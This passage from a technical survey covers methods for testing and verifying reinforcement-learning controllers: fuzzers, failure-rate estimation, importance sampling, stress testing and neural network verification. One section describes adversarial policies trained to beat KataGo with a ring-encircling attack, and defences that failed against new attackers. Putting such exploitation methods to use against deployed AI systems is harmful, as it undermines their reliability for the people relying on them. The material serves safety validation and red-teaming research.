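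4. If it passes, add the new start to the pool if it earned less reward than the start it came from, or if the episode was unlike earlier ones. Then return to step 2.

The rule about unfamiliar episodes is the tool's coverage guidance. Two Gaussian mixture models, which are sums of bell curves fitted to the data, estimate how densely earlier episodes have visited a state, p(s), and a pair of successive states, p(s, s′). The density of a whole episode is

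d = p(s₀) × Πₜ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)/p(sₜ)

An episode counts as new if d is below a threshold τ, usually 0.01. Because d is a product of many factors, it can quickly become very large or very small. If every factor is 1.1, the product after 300 steps is about 3 × 10¹², and if every factor is 0.9, it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most densities were either close to zero or extremely large, and that raising τ from 0.01 to 1 made little difference.

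### Whether coverage guidance helps

In the original evaluation, MDPFuzz found more failures with coverage guidance than without it. Mazouni and Gotlieb inspected its code and found serious bugs. In a task where several agents navigate together, the pool stored a reference to each start instead of a copy. The stored start changed as the simulation ran, so the pool filled with the final states of episodes. The sensitivity calculation also reran the same start without the nudge. In the walking task, about 20% of the supposedly changed starts were identical to the originals.

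The comparison was also doubtful. The code included a version without coverage guidance for only one task, and that version still spent the full computing time on calculating densities, which it then ignored.

Mazouni and Gotlieb repaired the code and added a proper version without coverage guidance for every task. They ran both versions for 12 hours per task, or 24 hours for the CARLA driving simulator. The version without coverage guidance found more failures in three of the four tasks, all except CARLA.

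They then rewrote the tool from its published description and tried it on seven tasks, giving each method 5,000 episodes so that speed gave no advantage. The version without coverage found at least as many failures in every task, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. Calculating coverage also more than doubled the running time in every task except CARLA. They tried 20 other settings of the mixture models, and none made coverage guidance worthwhile. Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks, so choosing starts by sensitivity and reward seems to help.

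Testers can also measure neuron coverage, the share of neurons in the controller's network that the tests have activated. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study by Trujillo and co-workers of two DQN models on the mountain car task. High neuron coverage did not coincide with high reward, and excessive exploration alone could maximise coverage. The study is small and its task is simple, but it gives testers little reason to trust neuron coverage as a measure of thoroughness.

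### Six methods with 12 hours each

Kang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, giving six methods 12 hours in each of three environments and repeating every run five times. Besides random testing and an updated MDPFuzz, they included four methods that look for variety in different ways:

- CureFuzz favours episodes whose states are unfamiliar to a small neural network that it trains as it goes.
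- G-Model generates starts with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.
- SeqDivFuzz stops an episode early if it resembles previous ones.
- QDFuzz sorts episodes by behaviour and looks for failures of each kind.

The table gives the average number of failures. Kang and colleagues also grouped the bipedal walker's failures by the robot's path, and the last column gives the number of groups.

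| Method | Failures, mountain car | Failures, bipedal walker | Failures, CARLA | Episodes run, bipedal walker | Groups of failures, bipedal walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz (updated) | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 359,301 | 13.0 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 444,764 | 15.8 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 131,919 | 16.4 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 100,906 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 87,379 | 2.0 |
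| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 7,413 | 2.0 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, mostly because it is fast. MDPFuzz beat it by only 2% on mountain car. In CARLA the lead was large but uncertain, because the standard deviation of MDPFuzz's count across runs was 55% of the average.

The ranking also depends on how long each episode takes to simulate. On the bipedal walker, 5.6% of QDFuzz's episodes failed, compared with 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random testing. If each episode had taken minutes instead of a fraction of a second, QDFuzz would probably have come first.

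The 11,945 failures may reflect fewer distinct weaknesses. Kang and colleagues counted two failures as distinct if either the start or the path differed, so many could be slight variations on one fall. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's failures formed only 2 groups, while random testing's formed 6.2 and G-Model's formed 10.4.

Different methods almost never found failures from the same start. This is limited evidence of variety, because two methods would rarely hit exactly the same start in such a large space even if they searched the same part of it. The groups are better evidence, and no method did best on this measure in every case. Kang and colleagues recommend combining a fast method with one that searches for varied failures.

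The updated version of MDPFuzz very probably had no coverage guidance, so its success need not contradict the replication. Kang and colleagues say they adopted the update because the replication had found simpler rules to be better, and they describe its guidance as lightweight and driven by sensitivity, but they do not state outright that it lacked coverage guidance.

The number of episodes supports the same conclusion. He et al. measured the original tool's analysis time on the bipedal walker at 0.97 seconds per episode, which would allow at most about 44,500 episodes in 12 hours. The updated version ran eight times as many, and the difference in hardware is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Both studies therefore support using sensitivity and reward to guide the search, but the newer one provides no evidence that the coverage calculation helps.

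The choice of MDPFuzz version also explains why the ranking of MDPFuzz and CureFuzz reversed between studies. When He and colleagues, who developed CureFuzz, compared it with the original MDPFuzz code on the bipedal walker, CureFuzz found 658 failures and MDPFuzz found 126. In the newer comparison, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in each of five runs, the same as the number of starts it was given. This suggests that it discards a start after one failure, which fits Kang and colleagues' report that it ran out of starts before the 12 hours were up.

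### Searching where the task looks hardest

Methods that follow the reward get little guidance when every success earns the same reward. In cart-pole, a start that passes with and without the nudge has a sensitivity of zero, so MDPFuzz never picks it. Lin and colleagues found that random testing needed an average of 492 episodes to find its first failure in cart-pole, compared with 1,617 for a quality-diversity search like QDFuzz, 2,183 for CureFuzz and 2,341 for MDPFuzz. Reward-guided methods may catch up later, because once they have found one failure they can find others near it.

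Lin and colleagues' own method, Prior Random Testing, does not use the reward. It spreads the tests out, beginning where a person would expect the task to be hardest. Suppose each starting state is a single number between 0 and 1, and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes close to 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, and the one after that goes close to 0.5, which is only 0.2 from the nearest. When a starting state has several numbers, the method sets them one at a time. At each step it sets the number with the widest gap between tested values, then considers only earlier tests with similar values for that number.

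This rule gives priority to the edges of the range. That suits cart-pole, where the hardest starts have the cart far from the middle and the pole leaning and moving fast. In mountain car, the hardest start should be at rest in the valley, so Lin and colleagues give priority to the middle of the range instead.

Their method needed 63 episodes in cart-pole, 70 in lunar lander (random testing needed 533) and 525 on a humanoid robot (random testing needed 1,261). On the humanoid, its lead over some of the other methods may have been chance. It also had the advantage of a human hint, which the others lacked.

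The hint was slightly wrong for mountain car, where the failures lay to one side of the expected spot. The method needed 444 episodes, while MDPFuzz needed only 96 because low rewards around the failures guided its search. But the 96 excludes the 2,000 passing starts that MDPFuzz was given beforehand. At this controller's failure rate, collecting those starts at random would already have turned up one failure on average.

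### Evolution and backtracking

STARLA uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of test cases, combines and mutates the best of them, and repeats. Ranking the tests that pass is difficult. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, STARLA uses the controller's Q-values to turn each episode into a string of zeros and ones. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates from the string how likely the episode is to fail. This estimate lets the search improve even when all rewards are equal. STARLA needs labelled episodes to train the forest and works only with controllers that learn Q-values. Its developers applied it to cart-pole and mountain car.

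In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues look for dangerous moments without involving the controller. Their program solves the task by depth-first search, trying one action after another until it reaches the goal. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it backtracks and tries a different action. In the video game Super Mario Bros., for example, it might run into a pit, return to a moment before the fall and jump instead.

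The search produces one successful route and a list of the states on it where the search backtracked. Tappler and colleagues call these boundary states, because one wrong action there makes disaster unavoidable. A test replays the route's actions up to a boundary state, or to a few steps before or after it, and then hands over to the controller. The test fails if the controller reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps.

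If the environment is random, trying an action once may not reveal all of its possible outcomes. To see an outcome of probability p with confidence c, the search has to try the action at least log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) times. Seeing a 10% outcome with 90% confidence takes 22 tries for every action in every state.

The successful route shows that an escape exists from each of these states, so an unsolvable test is unlikely. But the controller might never reach some of these states on its own, so a failure there may not matter much in use. The tests also stay close to one route and can miss dangers elsewhere.

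### Predicting failures without running the simulator

A surrogate model is a learned predictor that stands in for the simulator and takes little compute to run. INDAGO, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella, builds on a failure predictor by Uesato and co-workers. It trains a small neural network on the log of the controller's training to predict from an episode's starting conditions whether the episode failed. INDAGO then searches for starting conditions that raise the predicted probability of failure and runs only the highest-scoring ones in the simulator.

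Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, use the rest of the log as well. Their surrogate learns from the observations and actions at every step, and then imagines how an episode would unfold:

1. A network turns the start into an internal state.
2. The model predicts the action that the controller would take, and from it the next internal state. It repeats this step by step.
3. At each step it also estimates the probability that the episode ends there, and whether an ending there would be a failure.
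4. The score is the sum of the failure predictions, each weighted by the probability that the episode ends at that step. The program averages the score over several imagined episodes.

Suppose the estimated chances that an episode ends at steps 1, 2 and 3, if it gets that far, are 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The weights are then 0.1, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.45. With failure predictions of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.56.

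Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 simulator runs and counted the failures it found that were not already in the training log. They combined ten copies of each surrogate and tried several search algorithms with the combined model. The table shows each surrogate with its best search algorithm.

| Task | DreamTest | Best other surrogate | Best method without a surrogate of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
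| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| Humanoid robot | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| DonkeyCar (driving by camera) | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

The difference between the first two columns could be due to chance on the humanoid, but not on the other two tasks. Random testing found 0.5 failures in the parking task. MDPFuzz did little or no better, finding 0.5 with coverage guidance and 0.7 without it, though 50 runs are hardly enough for a fuzzer to become effective.

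Imagining the episode helps most when the outcome depends on a long interaction. For comparison, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the same model's representation of the start, with no imagined episode. On DonkeyCar, the classifier scored 0.177 for ranking quality, compared with 0.393 when the episode was imagined (a perfect ranking scores 1). On the humanoid, where the starting pose largely decides whether the robot falls, the two methods scored about the same.

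Excluding known failures was important because INDAGO's searches begin from failures in the log, and earlier evaluations counted every failure the searches returned. When Xu and colleagues ran DreamTest with the genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar, it produced 36.8 failures on average, but 33 of those were exact copies from the log.

Another weakness of the log is that each label describes the controller as it was at that point in training. When Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 of the parking starts with the final controller, 71 changed from failure to pass and 20 from pass to failure. These changes affected only 2% of the starts, but the log had recorded only about 118 failures among the 4,547, so roughly three in five of the recorded failures no longer occurred.

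In the other two tasks, the changes went in both directions in similar numbers (439 and 406 on the humanoid, 227 and 291 on DonkeyCar). Some may be due to chance in the simulation rather than further training. Either way, a tester should rerun logged failures before relying on them. DreamTest still ranked failures best on average after the correction.

### Test suites for more than one controller

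Most of these searches produce tests for one controller, so a team that retrains it has to repeat the search. Betten and colleagues instead select tests that are likely to be hard for any controller. They run a set of policies on each candidate test and define its difficulty as the share that fail, except that a test every policy fails scores zero. With five policies, the hardest test is therefore one that four fail.

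To keep the tests varied, the search places each candidate test on a grid using two numbers that describe how the policies behaved. Each cell keeps only its hardest test. In four environments, the resulting suites exposed more weaknesses than tests selected with a single policy.

Such a suite is useful for comparing versions because every version is run on the same tests. But it takes several episodes per candidate and can miss a weakness that only the new controller has.

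### Opponents trained to win at Go

All the methods above choose only how an episode starts. In a game, a tester can instead train an opponent to exploit the controller's weaknesses at every move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which tested KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program against it, letting that program use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

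The adversary wins by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring, a strategy that does not require playing Go well. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The same attack worked on other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training KataGo on hand-made positions that feature the attack, alternating between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and using a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat the three defended programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring-shaped attack.

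Every defence in that study failed against a new opponent. The win rates apply to KataGo networks from around 2023 and 2024, and later networks could do better or worse.

### Retraining on the failures

Two of the Go defences tried to repair the program by training it on known failures. Kang and colleagues tried this systematically on the bipedal walker. For each search method, they mixed 10,000 steps from the failures it had found with 90,000 ordinary steps, and gave the failure steps ten times the weight. They continued training the controller on this mixture, then ran all six searches again for 12 hours.

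The table also gives the results on the 1,000 held-out random starts, 16 of which the original controller had failed. The "new" failures are on starts that the original controller had passed.

| Source of the failures | Same method's count, before → after | Change in random testing's count | Failures in 1,000 held-out starts (16 before) | Of these, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QDFuzz | 2,418 → 1,414 | +15% | 19 | 15 |
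| MDPFuzz | 8,952 → 7,203 | −11% | 13 | 9 |
| G-Model | 773 → 664 | +28% | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 → 75 | −18% | 16 | 14 |
| Random testing | 4,399 → 4,044 | −8% | 26 | 20 |
| CureFuzz | 804 → 804 | +48% | 17 | 13 |

Retraining the controller on QDFuzz's failures produced the largest drop in failures, 42%, when QDFuzz was also used to test the result. However, random testing found 15% more failures than before the retraining, and MDPFuzz found 31% more, so the retraining had reduced the kinds of failure QDFuzz looks for but increased others.

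The held-out starts show the same exchange. After retraining on MDPFuzz's failures, the controller passed 12 of the 16 starts it had originally failed but failed 9 it had passed, leaving 13 failures. These totals are too small to rank the repairs. After retraining on G-Model's failures, for instance, the held-out count fell slightly, but random testing, which runs hundreds of thousands of episodes, found 28% more failures.

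SeqDivFuzz found by far the fewest failures, but retraining the controller on them reduced the number of failures each of the six methods found. Kang and colleagues think this is because SeqDivFuzz removes near-duplicates. They used only one controller and one retraining procedure, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

He and colleagues report a larger improvement, a 73% drop in failures after they repaired a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. But that network had learned from labelled examples rather than by trial and error, so the researchers could inspect each failure, work out the correct action and add it as a new example. They also checked the repair only with CureFuzz, which had found the failures.

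### When a search finds nothing

Lin and colleagues ran G-Model 20 times on their mountain-car controller, with up to 100,000 episodes per run. It found no failures in 19 of the runs, although random testing of the same controller found 56 in 100,000 episodes. G-Model's generator had not converged during training and often produced starting states outside the permitted range. The researchers moved these to the edge of the range, but the failures were nearer the middle. Someone who saw only those 19 runs might have concluded that the controller was nearly perfect.

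An empty result from random testing is more informative than one from a guided search. If 56 in 100,000 starts fail, the chance of drawing 100,000 random starts without a failure is about 5 × 10⁻²⁵, so an empty result would practically rule out that failure rate. This calculation doesn't work for a guided search, because it doesn't sample starts according to how common they are. A tester can still check how well the guided search finds failures by running it on a controller with known ones, such as a mutant or an early version from training. If it finds them quickly, an empty result on the final controller is stronger evidence.

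The result of a search covers only the conditions that the search varied. Kang and colleagues changed the car's starting position in mountain car but kept its velocity fixed. Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the random seed in lunar lander, so every episode had the same landscape, and a controller that passed every episode could still crash on a different landscape. The search also misses any bad behaviour that its oracle does not count as a failure.

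KataGo's millions of training games against itself did not expose its weakness to the ring attack, because its opponents in those games played good Go. The weakness appeared only when somebody trained an opponent that played poorly.

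## Estimating how often a controller fails

A controller's failure rate is the probability that an episode fails when its start and random events come from a stated distribution, usually that of the conditions in which people will use the controller. The number of failures a search finds does not measure this rate, because it depends on how the search picks its starts. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to safety validation therefore treats estimating the failure rate as a separate task from finding a failure.

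### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a controller fails in a share p of episodes, and the episodes are independent. The chance that n episodes all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p, a tester can look for the value at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

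After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million failure-free episodes, or nearly three years on one simulator at 30 seconds per episode.

A controller that fails in more than 0.3% of episodes has less than a 5% chance of passing 1,000 in a row. That 5% is the procedure's risk of error. It doesn't mean that a controller that passes all 1,000 has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 0.3%, because that chance also depends on how many bad controllers people submit for testing.

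If some episodes fail, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p at which so few failures would be just 5% (or 10%) likely. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, calculate how many episodes it takes to show a rate below 5% with 90% confidence:

| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
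| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

They suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible. That weakens the guarantee, because each bound assumes the tester fixed the number of episodes in advance. A controller with a true failure rate of exactly 5% has a 10% chance of passing 45 episodes without a failure. If the tester extends a failed test to 77 episodes, and to 105 if it fails again, the controller's chance of passing rises to almost 18%.

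### Testing dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of episodes by testing dangerous starts more often than they occur in use and then correcting for it. If a start x has probability P(x) in use and Q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ = P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if episode i failed and 0 if it passed.

Suppose 1% of cart-pole's starts are hard, and the controller fails from one in 100 of these and from no others. Its failure rate is one in 10,000, so 10,000 random episodes would contain one failure on average. If the tester instead draws half of the episodes from the hard starts, about 50 episodes will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is still 50 × 0.02/10,000, or one in 10,000. The typical error is about 14% with 50 failures, compared with about 100% with one expected failure.

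Failures that the tester did not expect can distort the estimate. An easy start in this example has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so a single failure there would triple the estimate. If such failures are rare, most tests will miss them and give a rate that is slightly too low, while a few will give one that is far too high. If the tester never draws easy starts, the estimate leaves out those failures however many episodes it uses. Drawing some of the tests from the original distribution limits how large a weight can be. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this safeguard to language models.

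### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Importance sampling requires knowing roughly which starts are dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) learned this from the agent's training. Agents fail much more often early in training, and the researchers assumed that later failures would be similar. They trained a network on the early episodes to predict the probability f(x) that an episode starting from x would fail, given how far training had progressed. They then tested the final agent on starts drawn in proportion to P(x)√f(x), where P(x) is the start's normal frequency. If two starts are equally frequent but one has 100 times the predicted risk, it is tested 10 times as often. This weighting minimises the estimate's variance if the predictions are right.

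The table shows how many episodes they needed for an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate, 95% of the time.

| Task | Average episodes per failure (median of five agents) | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes, so estimating its failure rate by random testing would have cost more than training it.

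A poor predictor does not bias the estimate as long as every starting state that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected. But if the final agent fails in a way that earlier versions did not, the predictor may rate those starting states as safe, and a short test will usually miss them. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) fits a surrogate model to the system under test and uses it to choose the next tests, so it does not rely on earlier versions.

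### Disturbances at every step

Many failures depend on what happens during an episode as well as on how it starts. A tester can change the probability of gusts, sensor errors or other drivers' moves at every step. The weight of an episode is then the product of the ratios at each step. Over 200 steps, a ratio of 0.95 at every step gives a weight of about 0.00004, and a ratio of 1.05 gives about 17,000. A few episodes can therefore largely determine the estimate.

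In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) reduced this problem by training a network to choose the distribution of disturbances according to the current state. They repeatedly refitted the network to episodes that had failed or come close. They tested the method on a pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian, and two systems that keep aircraft from colliding with each other or with the ground, all with failure rates between 2 and 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 episodes, the average error was between 6% and 18%, compared with 28% to 81% for random testing.

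An older method that ignores the state underestimated the pendulum's failure rate by 54%, and it gave nearly the same answer in all ten trials. It had learned to push the pendulum over in only one of the two possible directions. Close agreement between repeated estimates is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error guarantee for a limited number of samples, which ordinary error bars do not provide.

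*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known use of importance sampling on a real vehicle. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the test rather than the self-driving car being tested. The simulated vehicles around the car mostly behaved as in records of real traffic, but at selected moments a neural network set the probability that one of them would make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Most moments of driving give no information about crashes, so the researchers discarded more than 99% of the steps and trained the network only on the critical ones.

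On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre drives in the test traffic and in 0.000016% in ordinary traffic, so each test crash counted on average as about 1/20,000 of a crash. Estimating the ordinary-traffic crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 drives in the test traffic. It would have taken 190 million in ordinary traffic, because that precision requires about 30 crashes.

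Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks, with virtual traffic added to what its software perceived. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each for ordinary traffic. These reductions depend on the traffic model. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the weights for crashes caused by cutting in will be about half what they should be. The study varied only the traffic and the road layout, so the rates do not cover bad weather.

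### The most probable failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for a controller's most probable failure, because almost any controller will fail if its surroundings are hostile enough. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into its lane at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats the search as a reinforcement-learning problem with the tester as the learner. At each step, the tester chooses a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the controller responds. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the tester's reward depends on how likely the disturbances were and whether a failure occurred. If one crash needs two gusts with a probability of 1% each and another needs three gusts with a probability of 10% each, the search should prefer the second, because it is ten times as likely.

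Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor did not.

Such a search shows developers what to examine first, but the probability of the most likely failure path can be far below the failure rate. If that path has a probability of one in a billion and 100,000 other failure paths are each half as likely, the failure rate is about one in 20,000.

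### Extrapolating from near misses

A tester who has seen no failures can still estimate the failure rate from how close the episodes came to failing. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a method by Jones and co-workers that gives each test a risk score, fits a straight line to the highest scores and extends it to the score that counts as failure. Suppose a score of 10 means failure, and one episode in 10 scores above 4, one in 100 above 6, and one in 1,000 above 8. Each tenfold drop in frequency adds 2 to the score, so extending the line gives an estimate of about one failure in 10,000 episodes.

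The prediction fails if the tests did not include the kinds of cases that are dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested eleven language models on toxic user prompts, and the forecast of the highest risk was too low for all of them. They then trained models to make the forecast more accurate. For an agent in a grid with rare traps, this cut the squared error by a factor of 14, though training the agent only to earn more reward worked about as well. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, extrapolate from a language model altered to fail more often, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

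### Conditions of use

Each of these estimates applies to a particular mix of conditions. If a car fails on 0.1% of dry drives and 2% of wet ones, its failure rate is about 0.2% where 5% of drives are wet and 0.67% where 30% are. Running more episodes in the drier place makes the estimate for that place more precise, but it doesn't correct the error in using that estimate for the wetter place.

Training logs have the same weakness. *BlinkMimic* (2026), a paper on training a simulated humanoid to copy recorded movements, points out that the policy acts with added noise and under randomised conditions during training. Its training program therefore pauses at intervals to test the policy that would be released, a running average of recent versions, on the whole library of movements under deployment conditions. The program counts failures in these tests separately.

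GS and colleagues measured how sensor and action errors affect a controller's failure rate. They ran 10,000 episodes in each setting and counted an episode as a failure if the controller did not complete its task or exceeded a safety budget. One controller, which had to steer a simulated robot to a goal, failed in 2.9% of episodes. The upper bound on its failure rate was 3.3%, which met their limit of 5%. With random sensor errors scaled to 5% of each reading's range, it failed in 39% of episodes. With perfect sensors, errors of 10% in its actions left the failure rate almost unchanged.

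The measured failure rate depends just as much on how failure is defined. Another of their controllers, for a four-legged robot, failed to complete its task in 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%.

### The simulator and reality

These comparisons are between one simulation and another. GS and colleagues did not run their controllers on physical robots, and Feng and colleagues drove a real car among virtual vehicles. Neither study measures the difference between a controller's simulated and real failure rates. The 39% indicates only how large this difference could be if the simulator's sensors are too good.

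A controller's failure rate is hard to measure directly when failures are rare. Suppose a simulator gives a failure rate of one in 100,000, and the real robot then completes 100 runs without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the real failure rate could still be as high as 3%, or 3,000 times the simulated one. A short hardware trial can reveal a large mismatch between the simulator and the robot, but it can't confirm that the failure rate is very low.

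Running more simulated episodes will not reveal failures caused by something the simulator leaves out. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driving simulator without ambulances. A controller trained in it cannot tell an ambulance from other traffic, so it will drive on when it should pull over. They trained a model to predict such blind spots from corrections and demonstrations in the target environment, but tested it only on games.

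### Updates and random seeds

A bound also applies only to the policy that produced the episodes. If version 1 passes 1,000 episodes and version 2 passes another 1,000, the bound on each version's failure rate is 0.3%. Combining the 2,000 episodes to get a bound of 0.15% would require evidence that the update did not change the failure rate. If a controller keeps learning, every episode may come from a different version.

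A failure rate for one policy also does not apply to the method that trained it. GS and colleagues trained each of their controllers once, with a single random seed, so the 2.9% may be typical of that method or unusually good. Uesato and colleagues tested five agents on each task. In driving, the worst agent failed once every 200 episodes on average and the best once every 2,700. On the humanoid task, the averages ranged from one failure every 60,000 episodes to one every 180,000.

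Running more episodes makes the estimate for each agent more precise but does not reduce this spread. For a claim about the training method, the sample size is the number of training runs. If all five of five independently trained policies meet a requirement, by the same calculation as before, up to 45% of future runs could still produce a policy that does not.

A team that needs only one good policy can train several and keep the best, if its tests can tell them apart. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers picked a version that failed less than a third as often as the one random testing would select on average. Because luck helps a version rank first, the winner's estimated failure rate is likely to be too low, and the team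 should measure it again on new episodes.

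## Mathematical proofs about a controller and its environment

A mathematical proof covers every case in a stated set, so it can rule out failures too rare to appear in any practical number of sampled test episodes. Someone has to write the set, the requirement and usually the environment as formulas, which a computer must then analyze together. Some proofs cover only the network, while others cover the closed loop of the controller and a model of its environment.

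### Proofs about the network alone

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute a weighted sum z and output z if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which case applies to each unit, the whole network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can find its largest and smallest output. The difficulty is the number of combinations, which can reach 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, for a network with 300 ReLUs.

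In 2017, Katz and co-workers published Reluplex, an algorithm that avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input in the stated range that produces the forbidden output. If no such input exists, the property holds. Otherwise, the input it finds is a counterexample. The search builds on the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. It first lets the units' outputs differ from max(0, z), then repairs them one at a time, splitting the problem into two cases only when a unit keeps needing repair. Katz and co-workers also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

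"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tested its verifier on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLUs, roughly ten times as many as earlier verifiers could handle. The network's inputs described the position and motion of an intruding aircraft, and its outputs scored five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One property required that the network never rate "clear of conflict" best when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved several such properties and found counterexamples to others, though some runs took many hours.

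These networks became the standard example of a verified controller, but they did not learn by trial and error. Engineers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process and computed a score for every piece of advice by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes using known probabilities. The table of scores was too large for some aircraft hardware, so the engineers trained networks to reproduce it. Reluplex uses only a network's weights, so it works equally well on a policy from reinforcement learning. But the developers of such a policy usually have no table of good answers, which makes it harder to decide which properties to prove.

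An annual competition now compares the tools developed from this work. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers ran every tool on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before seeing the final tests. The 2026 contest aimed to compare the tools' scalability and speed objectively (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

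These tools still cannot verify many robot policies. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) reports that many verifiers accept only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs. Newer policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, and work on verifying these has only begun.

Even a complete set of proofs about the ACAS Xu networks would not show that two aircraft stay apart, because that depends on how the aircraft move after each piece of advice and on what advice the networks produce next.

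### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can be in at a given time, from any start in a given set. If the reachable set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe at that time. Computing this set exactly is usually too hard, so verifiers compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set has no unsafe states, neither does the true one. But if the larger set contains an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach that state.

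A system whose state is a single number x shows how this goes wrong. The state starts anywhere in [0, 1]. The controller is a single ReLU, u = −max(0, 2x − 1), and the next state is x + 0.1u. Suppose the next state must not exceed 0.95.

The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity separately. Since x lies in [0, 1], u lies in [−1, 0] and 0.1u in [−0.1, 0]. Adding the ranges of x and 0.1u gives [−0.1, 1.0], so the proof fails. The 1.0 comes from combining x = 1 with u = 0, which never happens, because the controller gives u = −1 when x = 1. The true range is [0, 0.9]. For x up to 0.5, u is 0 and the state doesn't change. Above 0.5, the next state is 0.8x + 0.1, which is at most 0.9.

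A tighter method writes its bounds on u in terms of x. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the curve max(0, 2x − 1) lies above the line 2x − 1 and below the line x. So u lies between −x and 1 − 2x, and the next state lies between

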